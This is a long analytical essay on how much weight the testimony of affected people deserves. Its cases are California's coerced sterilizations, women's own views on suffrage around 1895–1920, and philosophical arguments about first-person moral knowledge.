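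Some doubts about patients' testimony were reasonable, since some residents of these institutions could not have understood the operation, and a person with delusions can misreport events. But officials applied one label to a very mixed group, often for reasons unrelated to whether people could describe their own lives accurately. A woman whom Lira and Stern call Fortuna Valencia (they use pseudonyms for all patients) had eleven children, all within marriage. She struggled to care for them after her first husband died, and she later resisted supervision by the authorities. She scored relatively well on an intelligence test, in the "borderline" range, but the staff of Pacific Colony still decided that she was feebleminded if the term was defined by "any sort of social orientation."

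Officials also recorded disagreement as a symptom. They described one eighteen-year-old's family as "non-cooperative" and lacking the "ability to understand." In 1950 the parents of thirteen-year-old Miguel Hernández complained that placing him in Pacific Colony was mistreatment, and the superintendent reported that they did not "seem to acknowledge the boy's limitations." If officials would write this about any family that disagreed with them, the remark is not evidence that a particular family failed to understand.

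The eugenicist Leon Whitney defended this attitude at length in *The Case for Sterilization* (1934). He thought it "useless to ask" feebleminded or insane people whether they were satisfied, because most of them could not think constructively. They were so suggestible, he wrote, that one questioner could get them to praise the operation and another could get them to complain of ill-treatment. If that were true, their praise would be no more reliable as evidence than their complaints. Whitney nevertheless cited former patients whom he considered "intelligent enough to testify," nearly all of whom were in favor of the operation.

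Whitney could take a patient's side. He described a young woman whose surgeon told her, when she woke from an appendectomy, that he had also tied her tubes, as a kindness. Whitney was so indignant that he found exclamation marks "almost irresistible." He felt no such indignation about the many Californians whom doctors were sterilizing without asking them. California's law didn't even provide for a hearing, though Whitney would have replied that sterilization laws gave these patients ample protection. The more important difference was that nobody had diagnosed the young woman as feebleminded, so Whitney assumed that she was entitled to decide for herself.

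### What former patients told Gosney and Popenoe

Popenoe and the financier Ezra Gosney began tracking California's sterilizations in 1925. In 1928 they set up the Human Betterment Foundation to promote the practice, and Popenoe published separate articles on what patients and their relatives thought of the operation. In 1929 he and Gosney published a book on the results of 6,000 operations.

Whitney summarized their findings in *The Case for Sterilization*. People who had chosen sterilization were satisfied and even grateful. Of 173 people sterilized compulsorily, one-seventh, or about twenty-five, regretted it, and the rest were "either well pleased or not dissatisfied." That is not a trivial number of regrets, given that the program's promoters were asking the questions and the patients had agreed to answer them.

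The answers of the other six-sevenths are weaker evidence of contentment than Whitney supposed. The 173 people were less than 3% of the 6,000. They were all psychiatric patients, so we can infer little from their answers about people the state had classed as feebleminded, who made up most of those sterilized at Sonoma. The category "not dissatisfied" could also include people who were resigned to what had happened or had nothing they wanted to tell the investigators.

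Former patients had reasons to be careful, too. Whitney observed that people with manic depression often relapsed and had to go back to an institution. A patient who expected to return might well have hesitated to criticize the hospital to investigators who were in regular contact with its superintendent. Suppose that only two in every seven people who regretted the operation were willing to say so, and that nobody who was satisfied claimed to regret it. For one-seventh of the 173 to express regret, half of them must then have felt it:

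1/2 × 2/7 = 1/7

Nobody knows how candid the patients were, so the true figure could have been close to one-seventh or several times higher.

Most of the testimony came from written questionnaires, and Whitney admitted that the investigators could not ask follow-up questions. He warned that an older person might blame the operation for a loss of sexual vigor that was really due to age, which gave him a reason to discount some of the complaints, but he gave no similar warning about the praise.

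Gosney and Popenoe knew that patients' reports could reflect what the patients had expected or hoped for. Fred Clark, the superintendent of Stockton State Hospital, believed that vasectomies improved men's mental health, a theory he took from the Austrian endocrinologist Eugen Steinach. Wellerstein recounts that Gosney and Popenoe were skeptical, remarking that patients felt rejuvenated when they had expected to and had paid for it, and otherwise "got nothing but sterilization." The same doubt applies to favorable answers in their own survey.

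They also asked about sexual satisfaction, because many people confused sterilization with castration. Whitney gives the answers of two groups of women:

| Reported effect on sexual satisfaction | 109 women in one study | 155 women sterilized privately |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 22 (20%) | 56 (36%) |
| No change | 78 (72%) | 92 (59%) |
| Decreased | 9 (8%) | 7 (5%) |

These reports are useful on one narrow question, whether the operation commonly destroyed sexual feeling. The women knew more about their own sex lives than any doctor did, and if it had, far more of them would presumably have noticed. Whitney credited the improvements to relief from the fear of pregnancy, which is plausible, but that relief depends on not wanting a child. He acknowledged that many of those who testified had sought sterilization because they wanted no more children or feared passing on a defect. Their satisfaction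 therefore can't show how the operation affected a nineteen-year-old who had hoped for a family.

Whitney describes a woman who objected violently after her sterilization. Her doctors wrote to invite her back to the institution for an operation to restore her fertility, but she did not return. Whitney implies that she had not minded so much after all. But a few pages earlier he had said that authorities disagreed over whether sterilization could be reversed, and that he had never heard of a surgeon trying. The woman may also have doubted that the operation would work, or she may have been afraid to go back to an institution that had already operated on her against her will.

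### Consent as the price of release

Promoters of sterilization usually answered the charge of coercion by pointing to consent. *Human Sterilization*, a promotional pamphlet from the Human Betterment Foundation, referred to the family's consent, assuring readers that relatives agreed so readily that the state rarely needed to use its power to compel. It also said that the state usually applied sterilization to people "who are irresponsible," and did so "for the benefit of the State."

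In the 1928 passage that Lira and Stern quote, Popenoe wrote openly that if relatives refused sterilization, the institution might keep the patient "indefinitely in segregation," and that if they wanted the patient home, they "must permit sterilization first." Superintendents relied on this condition especially in the 1930s, when their institutions were overcrowded. A mother may have signed only to get her daughter back, so her signature, like a patient's, is weak evidence that she approved of the operation.

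Nebraska's highest court considered this bargain. A 1966 law let examiners make sterilization a condition of parole. The judges ruled that the order against one woman did not force her to have the operation, because it only kept her in the institution until she did. "The choice is hers," they wrote. According to the Minnesota history, this reasoning caused such an uproar that Nebraska repealed the law.

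Lake Tahoe News' *When California sterilized 20,000 citizens* (2016) describes a man and a woman whose records include consent. Timothy, who was 25, was at Stockton in 1935 because of same-sex encounters and a psychiatric diagnosis, and he agreed to his own sterilization. He may have seen it as a way out. He may also have hoped it would help him control desires that his doctors regarded as an illness, which would make his consent a possible case of an adaptive preference, meaning a preference shaped by narrow options. Silvia, a 20-year-old mother of a toddler, entered Pacific Colony in 1950. Her own mother, who apparently could not control her, approved the sterilization. Silvia had reportedly grown up in a violent home, which is some reason to doubt that her mother was the best judge of her interests.

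Relatives were affected people too. Whitney wrote of their "infinite relief from anxiety," and some parents must have been exhausted by caring for a disabled son or frightened that someone would abuse a daughter. Clark reported that few relatives objected and that many asked for the operation. He had an interest in saying so, but there is no reason to think he invented all the requests. They are good evidence about the burden on families but much weaker evidence about the patient's wishes, because a parent who would have to help raise a grandchild has her own interest in the operation.

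Courts later disagreed about whether a family could choose sterilization for a disabled relative. In 1979 a New Jersey court ruled that parents could make the decision if they met a demanding list of conditions. The case concerned Lee Ann Grady, whose parents believed sterilization would protect her independence. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada held that only the individual could choose a non-therapeutic sterilization, so nobody could choose it for a person who was incapable of choosing. Pham and Lerner, whom the Minnesota history quotes, objected that shutting out a caring family might "paradoxically silence the patient's voice." The legal scholar Gerald Robertson conceded that the Canadian rule might deny the operation to some people who would benefit, but defended it because of what states had done to disabled people as a group. Pham and Lerner's objection is strongest where a family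 knows how to interpret someone who cannot speak, but it does not apply to patients like Timothy, who could speak for themselves.

Some people did want to be sterilized. Whitney met a mother with Huntington's chorea, a fatal disease that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. One of her two children already had symptoms. She told him that if she had known when she married that the disease was hereditary, she would have had the operation. No institution was holding her, and she was describing the consequences of her own illness, so her testimony is hard to dismiss, although it comes through Whitney. It supports making sterilization available on request, which is a different reform from making it compulsory.

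Patients also gave evidence to one another. Whitney describes how prison doctors in Indiana persuaded men to accept voluntary vasectomies before the state had a sterilization law. A doubtful prisoner would ask whether anyone else had had the operation, and the doctor would send for a man who had, whose enthusiasm usually persuaded him. Patients at Sonoma gave each other a different account. Charlie Follett, whom the Center for Genetics and Society's *California's Dark Legacy of Forced Sterilizations* quotes at the age of 82, said that the doctors there told him nothing before his vasectomy. He knew what to expect because other boys had told him how much it hurt. "It seemed like they were pulling my whole insides out," he recalled. The foundation's pamphlet had called the operation harmless, which may have been true of lasting physical damage but did not account for the pain the boys described.

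### Families who objected at the time

Authorization papers from Pacific Colony show that people objected to sterilization before public opinion turned against eugenics, which a historian might miss by reading only the promoters' writings. Lira and Stern examined 2,006 requests that the institution sent to the state capital. Between 1928 and 1951, patients of Mexican origin accounted for 23.2% of its sterilization authorizations, although people of Mexican origin made up at most 6.5% of the state's population in the early twentieth century. These patients' parents were among the most active opponents of the program.

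Many refused to sign the consent forms, and several also sought outside help. The parents of the sixteen-year-old girl whose case the Pacific Colony staff first reviewed in 1936 objected on religious grounds and asked the Mexican consul in Los Angeles for help. The consul wrote to the institution and told the mother that no operation would take place without her consent. He was wrong about the law, but the family's resistance seems to have delayed the case for several years. A spiritual adviser also wrote to ask the institution to parole the girl without sterilizing her. Miguel Hernández's parents also enlisted the consul and wrote to Governor Earl Warren. Their letter led to a review of the boy's case, in which the superintendent defended his decision.

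Sara Rosas Garcia, a widow with nine children, took the state to court. In 1939, Pacific Colony had considered sterilizing her eldest daughter, Andrea, a nineteen-year-old patient there. Garcia's lawyer, David C. Marcus, worked without a fee. He argued that the operation would go against Andrea's "wishes and desires" and that the law gave her no remedy for a permanent injury. The judges ruled against Garcia two to one. The dissenter, Judge White, thought a patient should at least receive notice and a chance to defend herself, and wrote that withholding any hearing "partakes of the essence of slavery." Andrea's doctors sterilized her in 1941.

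These refusals deserve more weight than the signatures. Signing might get a child home, while refusing risked leaving the child in the institution for years. Few parents would take that risk without a serious objection, just as few slaves would have risked complaining about a master if they were content. Some parents also objected on matters where the doctors had no special expertise, including whether the operation violated the parents' religion and whether a state should disrupt a family's future in this way.

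The papers don't show how common objections were. Superintendents mentioned a refusal when they needed to explain why they were requesting an operation without the usual signature, and a family that disagreed but signed anyway would not appear as an objector. The parents' words also reached the file through the officials they were opposing. Patients' own views are even harder to find. In Lira and Stern's account, the only record of Andrea's opinion is Marcus's statement that she did not want the operation.

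### Hearing people decades later

Public officials eventually began to treat sterilized people as witnesses to a wrong. Virginia formally apologized in 2001, and California's governor did so in 2003. In 2013, North Carolina's legislature set aside $10 million to compensate victims the state could identify.

Courts were slower to act on what victims told them, and a court could believe a victim's whole account and still rule that the sterilization was legal. In 1980 the American Civil Liberties Union sued in Virginia on behalf of people the state had sterilized without their consent. The court ruled against them, in line with *Buck v. Bell*, which the Supreme Court has never overturned. Ten women who sued over sterilizations at a Los Angeles county hospital in the 1970s also lost, although the publicity led to changes in California's policies.

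California opened its own compensation program in January 2022 and took applications for two years. The legislature limited it to sterilizations for which the state was responsible, which excluded more than 200 women whom doctors at Los Angeles General Medical Center, a county hospital, may have sterilized without proper consent. The state-funded *Feasibility Study Exploring Forced/Involuntary Sterilization at Los Angeles General Medical Center*, by Estrada-Darley, Estrada-Miller and Alvarado, examined whether researchers could still identify these women.

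The researchers advertised on Spanish-language television and interviewed ten women, whose average age was nearly 76. Nine of the ten had gone to the hospital because of a pregnancy. Some said that staff had pressed them to sign a form, and others said that nobody had told them anything about sterilization. Most found out only later, when they tried to have another child and saw a doctor to learn why they couldn't. Until then they could not have objected, because they did not know they had been sterilized. A hospital survey in the 1970s might have counted some of them as satisfied patients.

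Only one of the women still had relevant medical records. Many had a child's birth certificate, which could show that they had been patients but not what the surgeon had done, and two had no documents at all. The hospital told the researchers that it knew of no surviving records for these women. Staff who might have confirmed or disputed their accounts would also have been old by then. In the 1970s, a lawyer could have requested the chart and questioned the surgeon.

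Anyone who distrusts Popenoe's survey because of who ran it should also question this study. The researchers advertised for people who believed doctors had sterilized them against their will, and the women may have hoped that the study would lead to compensation. Ten volunteers cannot show how often this happened. The researchers found that new interviews began to repeat the same themes after seven women, but the women had probably seen some of the same news coverage, so their accounts were not fully independent. Still, they had less to fear than Popenoe's respondents, because none of them depended on the hospital for her freedom. A medical examination could also often have tested the central claim, that a woman had been unable to conceive since a particular operation.

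The women's testimony was weaker evidence of the doctors' motives. They thought they had been targeted because of their language, immigration status, ethnicity and lack of insurance, and because no partner or relative was in the room. Most had arrived with their partners, but hospital staff had quickly separated them. They could testify directly to the separation, but they had to infer why a surgeon had chosen them. An investigator comparing many patients' charts could have tested their explanation far better than any of the women could alone.

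Most people who passed through institutions like Pacific Colony could not have had even this late and imperfect hearing. The average age of patients the colony approved for sterilization between 1928 and 1951 was eighteen. Someone who was eighteen in 1940 would have turned 100 in the year California began accepting claims.

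## What did women say about their own right to vote?

Many women told legislators whether they thought women should have the vote, by sending petitions, speaking at hearings and answering canvassers' postcards. In 1895 Massachusetts let women vote on the question. Women disagreed about it, and some of the best-organized opposition to suffrage came from women who said that most women did not want the vote. They may well have been right, but whether that was a good reason to deny the vote to the women who did want it is a separate question.

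### The women who organized against the vote

In 1882 thirteen women in Boston formed a committee to oppose municipal suffrage, the right to vote in city and town elections. People called them remonstrants, meaning protesters. They came from the city's old, wealthy families, according to the National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts*, and their husbands included state representatives, professors, doctors, lawyers and businessmen. One member, Annie Crocker, was married to a state senator, who warned that unless women opponents sent petitions, they would "wake up one fine morning" and find that the legislature had given women the municipal vote.

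The remonstrants wrote the petitions and male legislators read them out. Until about 1902 they mostly hired men to speak for them at hearings, because they thought women should not argue in public. In May 1895 they nevertheless formed a public organization, the Massachusetts Association Opposed to the Further Extension of Suffrage to Women. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society, its founders included Mrs. Henry O. Houghton, who had also belonged to the 1882 committee. The founders explained that while the suffragists stayed active, women who disagreed "should also testify to their opinion."

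Women made up nearly all of the association's members and leaders, although men advised it and a short-lived Man Suffrage Association helped found its newsletter, *The Remonstrance*. There is no good reason to think these women were merely repeating their husbands' views.

The British leaders were of even higher social rank. In August 1910 the Countess of Jersey chaired the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League. The Anti-Suffrage Review (1910) lists several other titled women on the league's executive committee, along with the novelist Mrs. Humphry Ward and the traveler Gertrude Bell. Six months later The Anti-Suffrage Review (1911) was the journal of a National League for Opposing Woman Suffrage, with the Earl of Cromer as president and the countess as his deputy.

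### The opponents' case

Women who opposed suffrage argued that they had more influence without the vote. One of them, Clara Leonard, wrote in 1884 that a woman could do most to purify politics by training her children, advising the men around her and learning what her community needed. Some opponents could point to their own careers. In *Anti-Suffrage Essays*, a collection of pieces by women opponents edited by Bernbaum (1916), the president of the Massachusetts anti-suffrage association, Katharine Balch, described its members. They included a former president who had served twenty years on the State Board of Charities and a founder who had sat on the state's prison commission.

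These women knew from experience that they could affect public policy without voting. A legislator may also have listened more readily to a woman who belonged to no party and could not vote him out. But their experience is weak evidence that other women could do the same, because a housemaid, for example, had little chance of joining a state board.

The opponents also thought the vote would be a burden. Bernbaum wrote that a conscientious woman could not accept the privilege of voting without the obligation, and that her life was already full of duties nobody else could perform. Alice George, a Wellesley graduate who wrote the first essay in his collection, added that women voters would have to serve on juries and give up their legal exemptions. For example, a newspaper contributor quoted in the Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016) pointed out that the law did excuse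 a wife who committed a misdemeanor in her husband's presence, on the presumption that he had coerced her.

Opponents also predicted that women's suffrage would make government worse. Bernbaum argued that party bosses and selfish interests get their supporters to the polls at every election, so other citizens have to vote just as regularly to offset them. If most women had no interest in politics, giving them the vote would add many voters who stayed at home. Women had no special authority on this prediction about elections merely because they were women. Anyone could test it against the western states where women already voted, and both sides tried to. *The Remonstrance* collected stories of failure from those states. Suffragists could cite Wyoming, where women had been able to vote since 1869 and had helped approve a state constitution that kept that right. But that ballot was also about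 statehood, so it does not show how many Wyoming women would have given up the vote if asked about it separately.

George's most general argument was that women didn't need the vote to protect their interests, because those interests didn't conflict with men's. She wrote that women "are not a class, they are a sex," and that the men of each social group represented its women. This is hard to reconcile with the marriage laws. In 1854 Susan B. Anthony was still petitioning for married women to control their own wages, and a wife's interests in that matter differed from those of a husband who wanted her money.

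### The Massachusetts referendum of 1895

In a nonbinding referendum on November 5, 1895, Massachusetts voters answered the question "Is it expedient that municipal suffrage be granted to women?" Women could take part because they had been able to vote for school committees since 1879, and the referendum was open to anyone with that right, as the title of the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Authorizing Persons Qualified To Vote For Members Of School Committees* indicates. The remonstrants, who opposed women's suffrage, urged women to stay away and declared in advance that not voting would mean "opposition or indifference."

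| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified to register and vote | about 575,000 | 560,802 |
| Voted yes | 22,204 | 86,970 |
| Voted no | 861 | 186,976 |
| Yes, as a share of votes cast | 96.3% | 31.7% |
| Yes, as a share of those qualified | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| No, as a share of those qualified | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| Cast no vote on the question | 96.0% | 51.2% |

Published totals often cause confusion because they combine men's and women's votes. Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* gives 109,174 votes in favor and 187,837 against, which are the sums of the separate figures in the table. When and Where in Boston's *Women's suffrage is overwhelmingly approved by Massachusetts voters* mistakenly gives 187,837 as the number of men who voted no. Some accounts put the women's "no" vote at 864, but only 861 fits the combined total.

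Both sides claimed that the women had supported them. Suffragists divided the 22,204 women who voted yes by the 23,065 who voted and got 96%. Opponents divided the same 22,204 by the 575,000 who could have registered and got a little under 4%. The suffragists' figure leaves out the women who did not vote, while the opponents' figure supports their case only if those women did not want suffrage.

The opponents' method is flawed, as applying it to the men shows. Only a third of qualified men voted against women's suffrage, but nobody took this to mean that the other two-thirds were willing to accept it. People recognized that a man might skip an advisory question for reasons unrelated to his opinion.

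Women had more reasons than men to skip the referendum. A woman who had never voted for a school committee had to go before the registrars first. Acton's local newspaper reported that "five brave ladies" of South Acton had done so, which suggests that it was unusual. Only twenty-one women in Acton registered, and twenty of them voted. Some suffragists wanted their own boycott because they thought a nonbinding referendum could do no good. Many women who opposed suffrage presumably stayed away, as the remonstrants had asked, although a few in neighboring Concord registered only "to be able to vote against it."

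The opponents also cited women's low turnout in school elections. When Massachusetts women first got the school vote, fewer than 5% had registered and only 2% voted, according to the Lincoln Historical Society's *The Women of Lincoln and the 19th Amendment*. But women considered the right to choose among male school board candidates too trivial to bother with, and until 1892 they also had to pay a poll tax to use it. One suffragist quoted in Primary Research's *Woman Suffrage in Massachusetts* called the school vote "a palpable sham" as a test of whether women wanted to be voters. A suffrage leaflet on DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, pointed out that most Massachusetts men did not vote either, except in presidential years.

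The returns do put some limits on what women could have wanted. If half of the women who favored suffrage voted, then there were about 44,000 of them, or 8% of those qualified. If only one in ten voted, there were about 222,000, or 39%. For a majority of women to have been in favor, fewer than one supporter in thirteen can have voted:

22,204 / 287,500 = 7.7%

That is possible, given how rarely women voted in school elections. But a woman who wanted the vote had much more reason to turn out for this question than for a school board, so supporters were more likely a minority in 1895. The returns are almost no help in estimating how many women were opposed, because the opposition's leaders had told their followers not to vote.

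The Woman's Journal, the suffragists' newspaper, conceded that most women were indifferent to the question. It claimed only that most of those with a lively interest in it wanted to vote. The concession is credible because a suffrage paper had no motive to exaggerate women's indifference.

Opponents soon used the referendum result outside the state. Within a month, Lowell and Saunders, officers of the Man Suffrage Association, published an analysis, *The woman suffrage vote*, which women opponents in Albany, New York, reprinted. In another Albany leaflet, *No woman suffrage vote*, the Women's Anti-suffrage Association for New York's Third Judicial District cited the referendum to argue that women would not get the vote until most of them wanted it.

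In 1913 a Massachusetts bill would have let women vote yes or no on suffrage again, and suffragists worked against it. Bernbaum thought they feared that an official count would reveal how few supporters they had. He may have been right, but they also had reason to expect that their opponents would again count every woman who stayed home as a vote against suffrage.

### Petitions and postcards

The *Woman's Journal* reported that wherever women had petitioned on both sides, suffragists outnumbered opponents by at least five to one, and often by fifty or a hundred to one. Petitions count only people who were asked to sign, so the ratio partly reflects how hard each side worked to collect signatures. It is also biased in the suffragists' favor, because many opponents believed that women should keep out of public controversy, and those who held this view most sincerely may have been the least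 likely to sign. Kate Gannett Wells told a Massachusetts legislative committee that anti-suffrage women had never had the time or even the wish to come before the public.

Hansard's *Petition Against Woman Suffrage* (1909) records that in March 1909 a member of the British Parliament presented a petition from 243,852 women "of all classes" against giving women the parliamentary vote. This is good evidence that opposition extended well beyond a few aristocratic families. It does not show that most British women were opposed, though *The Anti-Suffrage Review* (1912) later claimed that "the vast majority" were.

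The Women's National Anti-Suffrage League tried to support that claim by asking women who could already vote in local elections to say by postcard whether they also wanted the parliamentary vote. The Spectator (1910) reported that 9,845 women had so far said no and 2,520 had said yes, so about 80% of the replies were negative. These women were unusually good witnesses in one respect, because many must have known from local elections what voting involved.

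The canvass had two serious weaknesses. The percentage covers only women who replied, and those who agreed with the League may have been more likely to answer its postcard. Canvassers also collected some answers in person, as The Spectator's *The New Parliament and Woman Suffrage* admitted, and a woman who did not care much either way might easily have told them what they seemed to want to hear. The same issue of the magazine that reported the League's figures also printed a letter from a Lady Chance, who cited another canvass of women with the opposite result.

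When two canvasses of women disagree this much, the canvassers' methods probably had a large effect on the answers. In the village of Hawkhurst in Kent, the two sides dealt with this by running a canvass together, checking the figures together and agreeing not to argue with anyone. *The Spectator* thought the result suggested that the League's larger canvass was fairly accurate. The joint canvass is therefore better evidence for the opponents than anything the League collected alone, but it covered only one village. It also included voters' wives, whose views may have differed from those of the women who could vote in local elections.

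### Women whom the leaders did not speak for

Critics said that the Massachusetts association was a club for rich women. Balch replied that its 36,761 members lived in 443 cities, towns and villages and included teachers, stenographers, nurses, cooks and housemaids. She did not say how many members had each job. Her list would have been accurate even if nearly all the members were wealthy, so it shows that some working women opposed suffrage but not that the association represented working women.

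The association's size also weakens Bernbaum's argument. He dismissed the suffragists because, by their own claims, they represented only 5% to 10% of Massachusetts women. The association's members would have been about 6% of the women qualified to vote in 1895, and a smaller share by 1916 because the population had grown. By the same reasoning, the association did not speak for women either.

Some opponents worried about other women voting, not just about having to vote themselves. According to the National Park Service's history, they feared that working-class, immigrant and nonwhite women would have as much say in public affairs as educated white women. The women they had in mind were affected people too, and leaders who did not want them to vote were unlikely to report their wishes faithfully. This is a case of elite capture, in which the best-placed members of a group come to speak for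 all of it.

It is harder to find out what working-class women wanted. The suffrage campaign of 1915 never got going in the mill city of Lowell, and the few rallies there attracted little attention, according to the National Park Service's *The 1915 Massachusetts Referendum*. Mill workers may have been uninterested, or the campaigners may not have appealed to them. In Britain, a supporter of a suffrage bill said in a 1905 debate that working women made up more than 95% of the women voters in one ward of Nelson, a Lancashire textile town, and at least 90% in Bolton (Hansard, 1905). He wanted to show that the bill would not merely enfranchise ladies. If he was right about such towns, the League's postcards may have reached many working women, and its results would then be harder to dismiss as the opinion of the rich.

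Black women in Boston were also divided. Josephine St. Pierre Ruffin, who had founded a club for Black women there, wrote for suffrage in the August 1915 issue of *The Crisis*, the magazine of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The National Park Service's *The 1915 Suffrage Referendum in Massachusetts* quotes her as expecting that equality of the sexes would bring "more progress toward equality of the races." Maria Baldwin, a school principal, argued in the same issue that teachers were used to devoting themselves to ideals and would bring that habit to voting. But in 1913, Boston newspapers had reported that other Black women were forming an association against suffrage.

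Some Black opponents of suffrage, like white opponents, believed in separate roles for men and women. Others objected because they expected the vote to exclude them, and they had reason to. According to Mount Holyoke College, white suffragists often kept Black women out of local chapters and made it difficult for them to register for the 1913 suffrage parade in Washington. In Kentucky, after more Black women than white women reportedly voted on a school question in 1902, the legislature took the school vote away from all women in three cities.

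A canvasser who recorded such a woman as opposed to suffrage would have misunderstood her. She was predicting that white officials would not let her vote, which is different from thinking that women should not have the right to. The appropriate response would have been to ask for a suffrage law that protected Black voters, because leaving all women without the vote would not have met her objection.

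### Declining a right and denying it to others

A woman who said she did not want to vote was the best authority on her own wishes, but if she said that no woman should vote, she had no special knowledge of what other women wanted or needed. The League's postcard asked women about their own wishes, while the Massachusetts ballot asked whether the state should grant the vote to women in general. A woman with no interest in politics could consistently have said no to the postcard and yes to the ballot. So even if the League's 80% figure were accurate, it would not show that 80% of these women wanted to stop others from voting.

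Alice Stone Blackwell, a Massachusetts suffragist, replied to the opponents in *Women Do Not Want It* (1912). She argued that a persistent few had won every improvement in women's position while most women were indifferent. When Susan B. Anthony petitioned in 1854 for married women to control their wages, many women slammed the door on her and told her they had all the rights they wanted. Blackwell also quoted an 1851 article by Harriet Taylor Mill, who thought that custom could harden people to any degradation and that women learned from childhood to find submission attractive.

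Blackwell's history shows that women had often been indifferent to reforms that nearly everyone later approved of, but she chose reforms that had succeeded. A eugenicist could equally have said that people never appreciate a reform until they have felt its benefits, and Whitney did treat patients' objections to sterilization as something that good results would overcome. So the indifference of the people affected is weak evidence against a reform and no evidence for it.

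The wages petition better illustrates the difference between declining a right and denying it to others. A wife who was happy for her husband to control her wages could have kept handing them to him after the law changed. Her refusal to sign protected no choice of her own, but it made it harder for other wives to keep what they earned.

The opponents replied that voting was different because women could not decline it so easily. A pamphlet by Alice Hill Chittenden, listed by the Massachusetts Historical Society, declared in its title that opponents did not intend to have the ballot "Forced on Majority Because Minority Wants It." No law would have made women vote, but many would have felt obliged to. While no women voted, an opponent had as much say at an election as her suffragist neighbor. Once both could vote, she would have to go to the polls or let her neighbor's vote count unopposed.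 If politicians began to treat women as voters with party loyalties, she might also lose some of the influence she had as a disinterested petitioner.

These burdens were real, and women who expected to bear them deserved a hearing. But keeping the old law also burdened women who wanted to vote, because it left them no lawful way to do so. If the law changed, women who disliked voting could still stay at home, perhaps with a bad conscience, as most men did in many elections. The legislature could also have dealt with jury service and a wife's legal exemptions separately. The opponents' testimony is therefore a good argument against compulsory voting, and perhaps for keeping some exemptions, but a much weaker argument against letting other women vote.

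This conclusion depends on whether the vote is a right. George denied that it was. She thought the state should give the responsibility of government to the people best equipped for it, as it might choose its judges. If she was right, a woman who wanted to vote had no more claim to do so than a man who wanted to be a judge, and widespread unwillingness among women would be a reasonable ground for not giving them the vote. But if people who must obey a law are entitled to a say in making it, one woman's lack of interest cannot cancel another's claim. Women could report what they wanted and feared, but counting their wishes could not settle which view was correct.

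George also had to explain why the state should treat men differently. Bernbaum worried about voters who stayed at home but did not propose taking the vote from the many men who did. The opponents could answer that men dealt with tariffs, taxes and trade in their work, but some of the association's own members were insurance agents, shopkeepers and lawyers.

### What the opponents did in 1920

The Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote in August 1920, and the Massachusetts association dissolved soon afterward, according to Mass Moments. Many of its former supporters registered to vote. One of them told the *Boston Globe* as she cast her first ballot that she had not believed in suffrage, "but it's come." She said she was doing her political duty, as she had when she fought against the ballot.

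She said that she felt obliged to use her vote, but she did not say that she was glad to have it, so her voting does not prove that she had been wrong about what she wanted. Opponents had predicted that conscientious women would feel this obligation. She treated it as an ordinary duty that she could manage, so her example supports their claim that the vote would bring a duty but not their claim that the duty would be heavy.

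More than 70,000 Boston women had registered to vote by the October 1920 deadline, up from about 17,000 who had previously registered for school elections, according to the National Park Service's *Women Take the Ballot Seriously*. Officials turned away thousands more who were still in line when registration closed. Black women voted in large numbers even though someone had circulated a fake flyer to intimidate them. A woman who didn't vote in the advisory referendum of 1895 might well have voted once her vote could help choose a president.

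Even so, only about 20% of Massachusetts women voted in November 1920, and women did not match men's turnout until 1980. Bernbaum's prediction that many women would stay at home was correct for a long time. But unlike women who stayed at home in 1895, those who skipped an election in 1920 could count on another chance to vote if they changed their minds.

The later acceptance of women's suffrage is weaker evidence for the reform than it looks. Blackwell wrote in 1912 that everybody approved of the earlier changes in women's position "because they have become accomplished facts." If people tend to approve of whatever arrangement they live under, women's contentment with the law was weak evidence for it both before 1920, when they lacked the vote, and afterward.

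## Why might affected people judge a practice better than others, and when might they not?

The women who opposed suffrage knew their own lives as well as the suffragists did, yet the two groups reached opposite conclusions about the vote. Being affected by a practice doesn't guarantee a correct judgment about it, but several philosophers think it improves a person's chances, because affected people learn things from experience that others can't easily learn. Elizabeth Anderson offers another reason, that people who benefit from a practice are biased judges of it.

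### Knowing one's own life

Borman argued in 2020 that each person is best placed to understand their own experiences and interests. Chamberlain explains the view as covering moral claims that a speaker could naturally put in the first person, such as "that's demeaning to me." Borman therefore thinks Native Americans are the people to ask whether "Redskins" is an offensive name for a sports team, and that women who wear headscarves can best say whether a public ban would free or oppress them.

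His most convincing example is Down syndrome. People who don't have the condition or know anyone who does typically underestimate how good life with it can be. They are mistaken about what someone else's life is like, and people with Down syndrome and their families can correct them.

The argument is weaker when a question involves several people's interests. Borman says elderly people are well placed to judge whether it is much worse for a young person to die than for an old one. An eighty-year-old can say how much her remaining years matter to her, and she remembers being twenty. But she has a stake in the answer, and her experience doesn't tell her how to weigh her years against a stranger's. Borman can reply that young people should testify too, since he thinks everyone a decision affects has some advantage in judging it. This is a good reason to ask everybody, but as Chamberlain points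 out, it gives little help in deciding whose views to seek first. It is no more helpful when the witnesses disagree.

People also misjudge their own situations. *The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity in Perception* (Nelson, 2010) reviews research suggesting that members of stigmatized groups can recognize discrimination in society but fail to see that they are victims of it themselves. One explanation is that seeing oneself as a victim threatens one's sense of control. Other psychologists have argued that blaming prejudice for a failure protects self-esteem, which would lead people to see too much discrimination. These findings are a reason to check what people report about themselves, but they don't justify outsiders in preferring their own guesses, because outsiders usually know less and can be wrong in a consistent direction, as they are about Down syndrome.

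### Practice at recognizing a wrong

In 1999 the philosopher Karen Jones described a fictional man named Peter, who sincerely opposes racism and sexism but is bad at noticing them. He can spot blatant cases, and he can sometimes see a subtler one when somebody explains it, but he can't then pick out the next one himself. The women he lives with tell him that the three men who share their house are racist and sexist and should leave. Chamberlain thinks Peter should believe the women, provided they seem to have judged carefully and he has good reason to think they are better judges than he is.

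According to Jones, the women have a skill they gained from richer experience with a certain kind of moral problem. She says people can acquire such experience through their social position or by choice. A man who had spent years investigating harassment complaints might therefore have the skill too.

The skill matters most when someone like Peter has noticed nothing. Suppose the women object to 90% of sexist remarks and 10% of harmless ones, while Peter objects to 40% of sexist remarks and 5% of harmless ones. The women are then 9 times as likely to object to a sexist remark as to a harmless one (0.90 / 0.10), and Peter is 8 times as likely (0.40 / 0.05), so his objections are almost as good evidence as theirs. But the women are 9 times as likely to let a harmless remark pass as a sexist one (0.90 / 0.10), whereas Peter is only about 1.6 times as likely (0.95 / 0.60). If the women object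 to a remark and Peter noticed nothing wrong, his not noticing is therefore only weak evidence against them.

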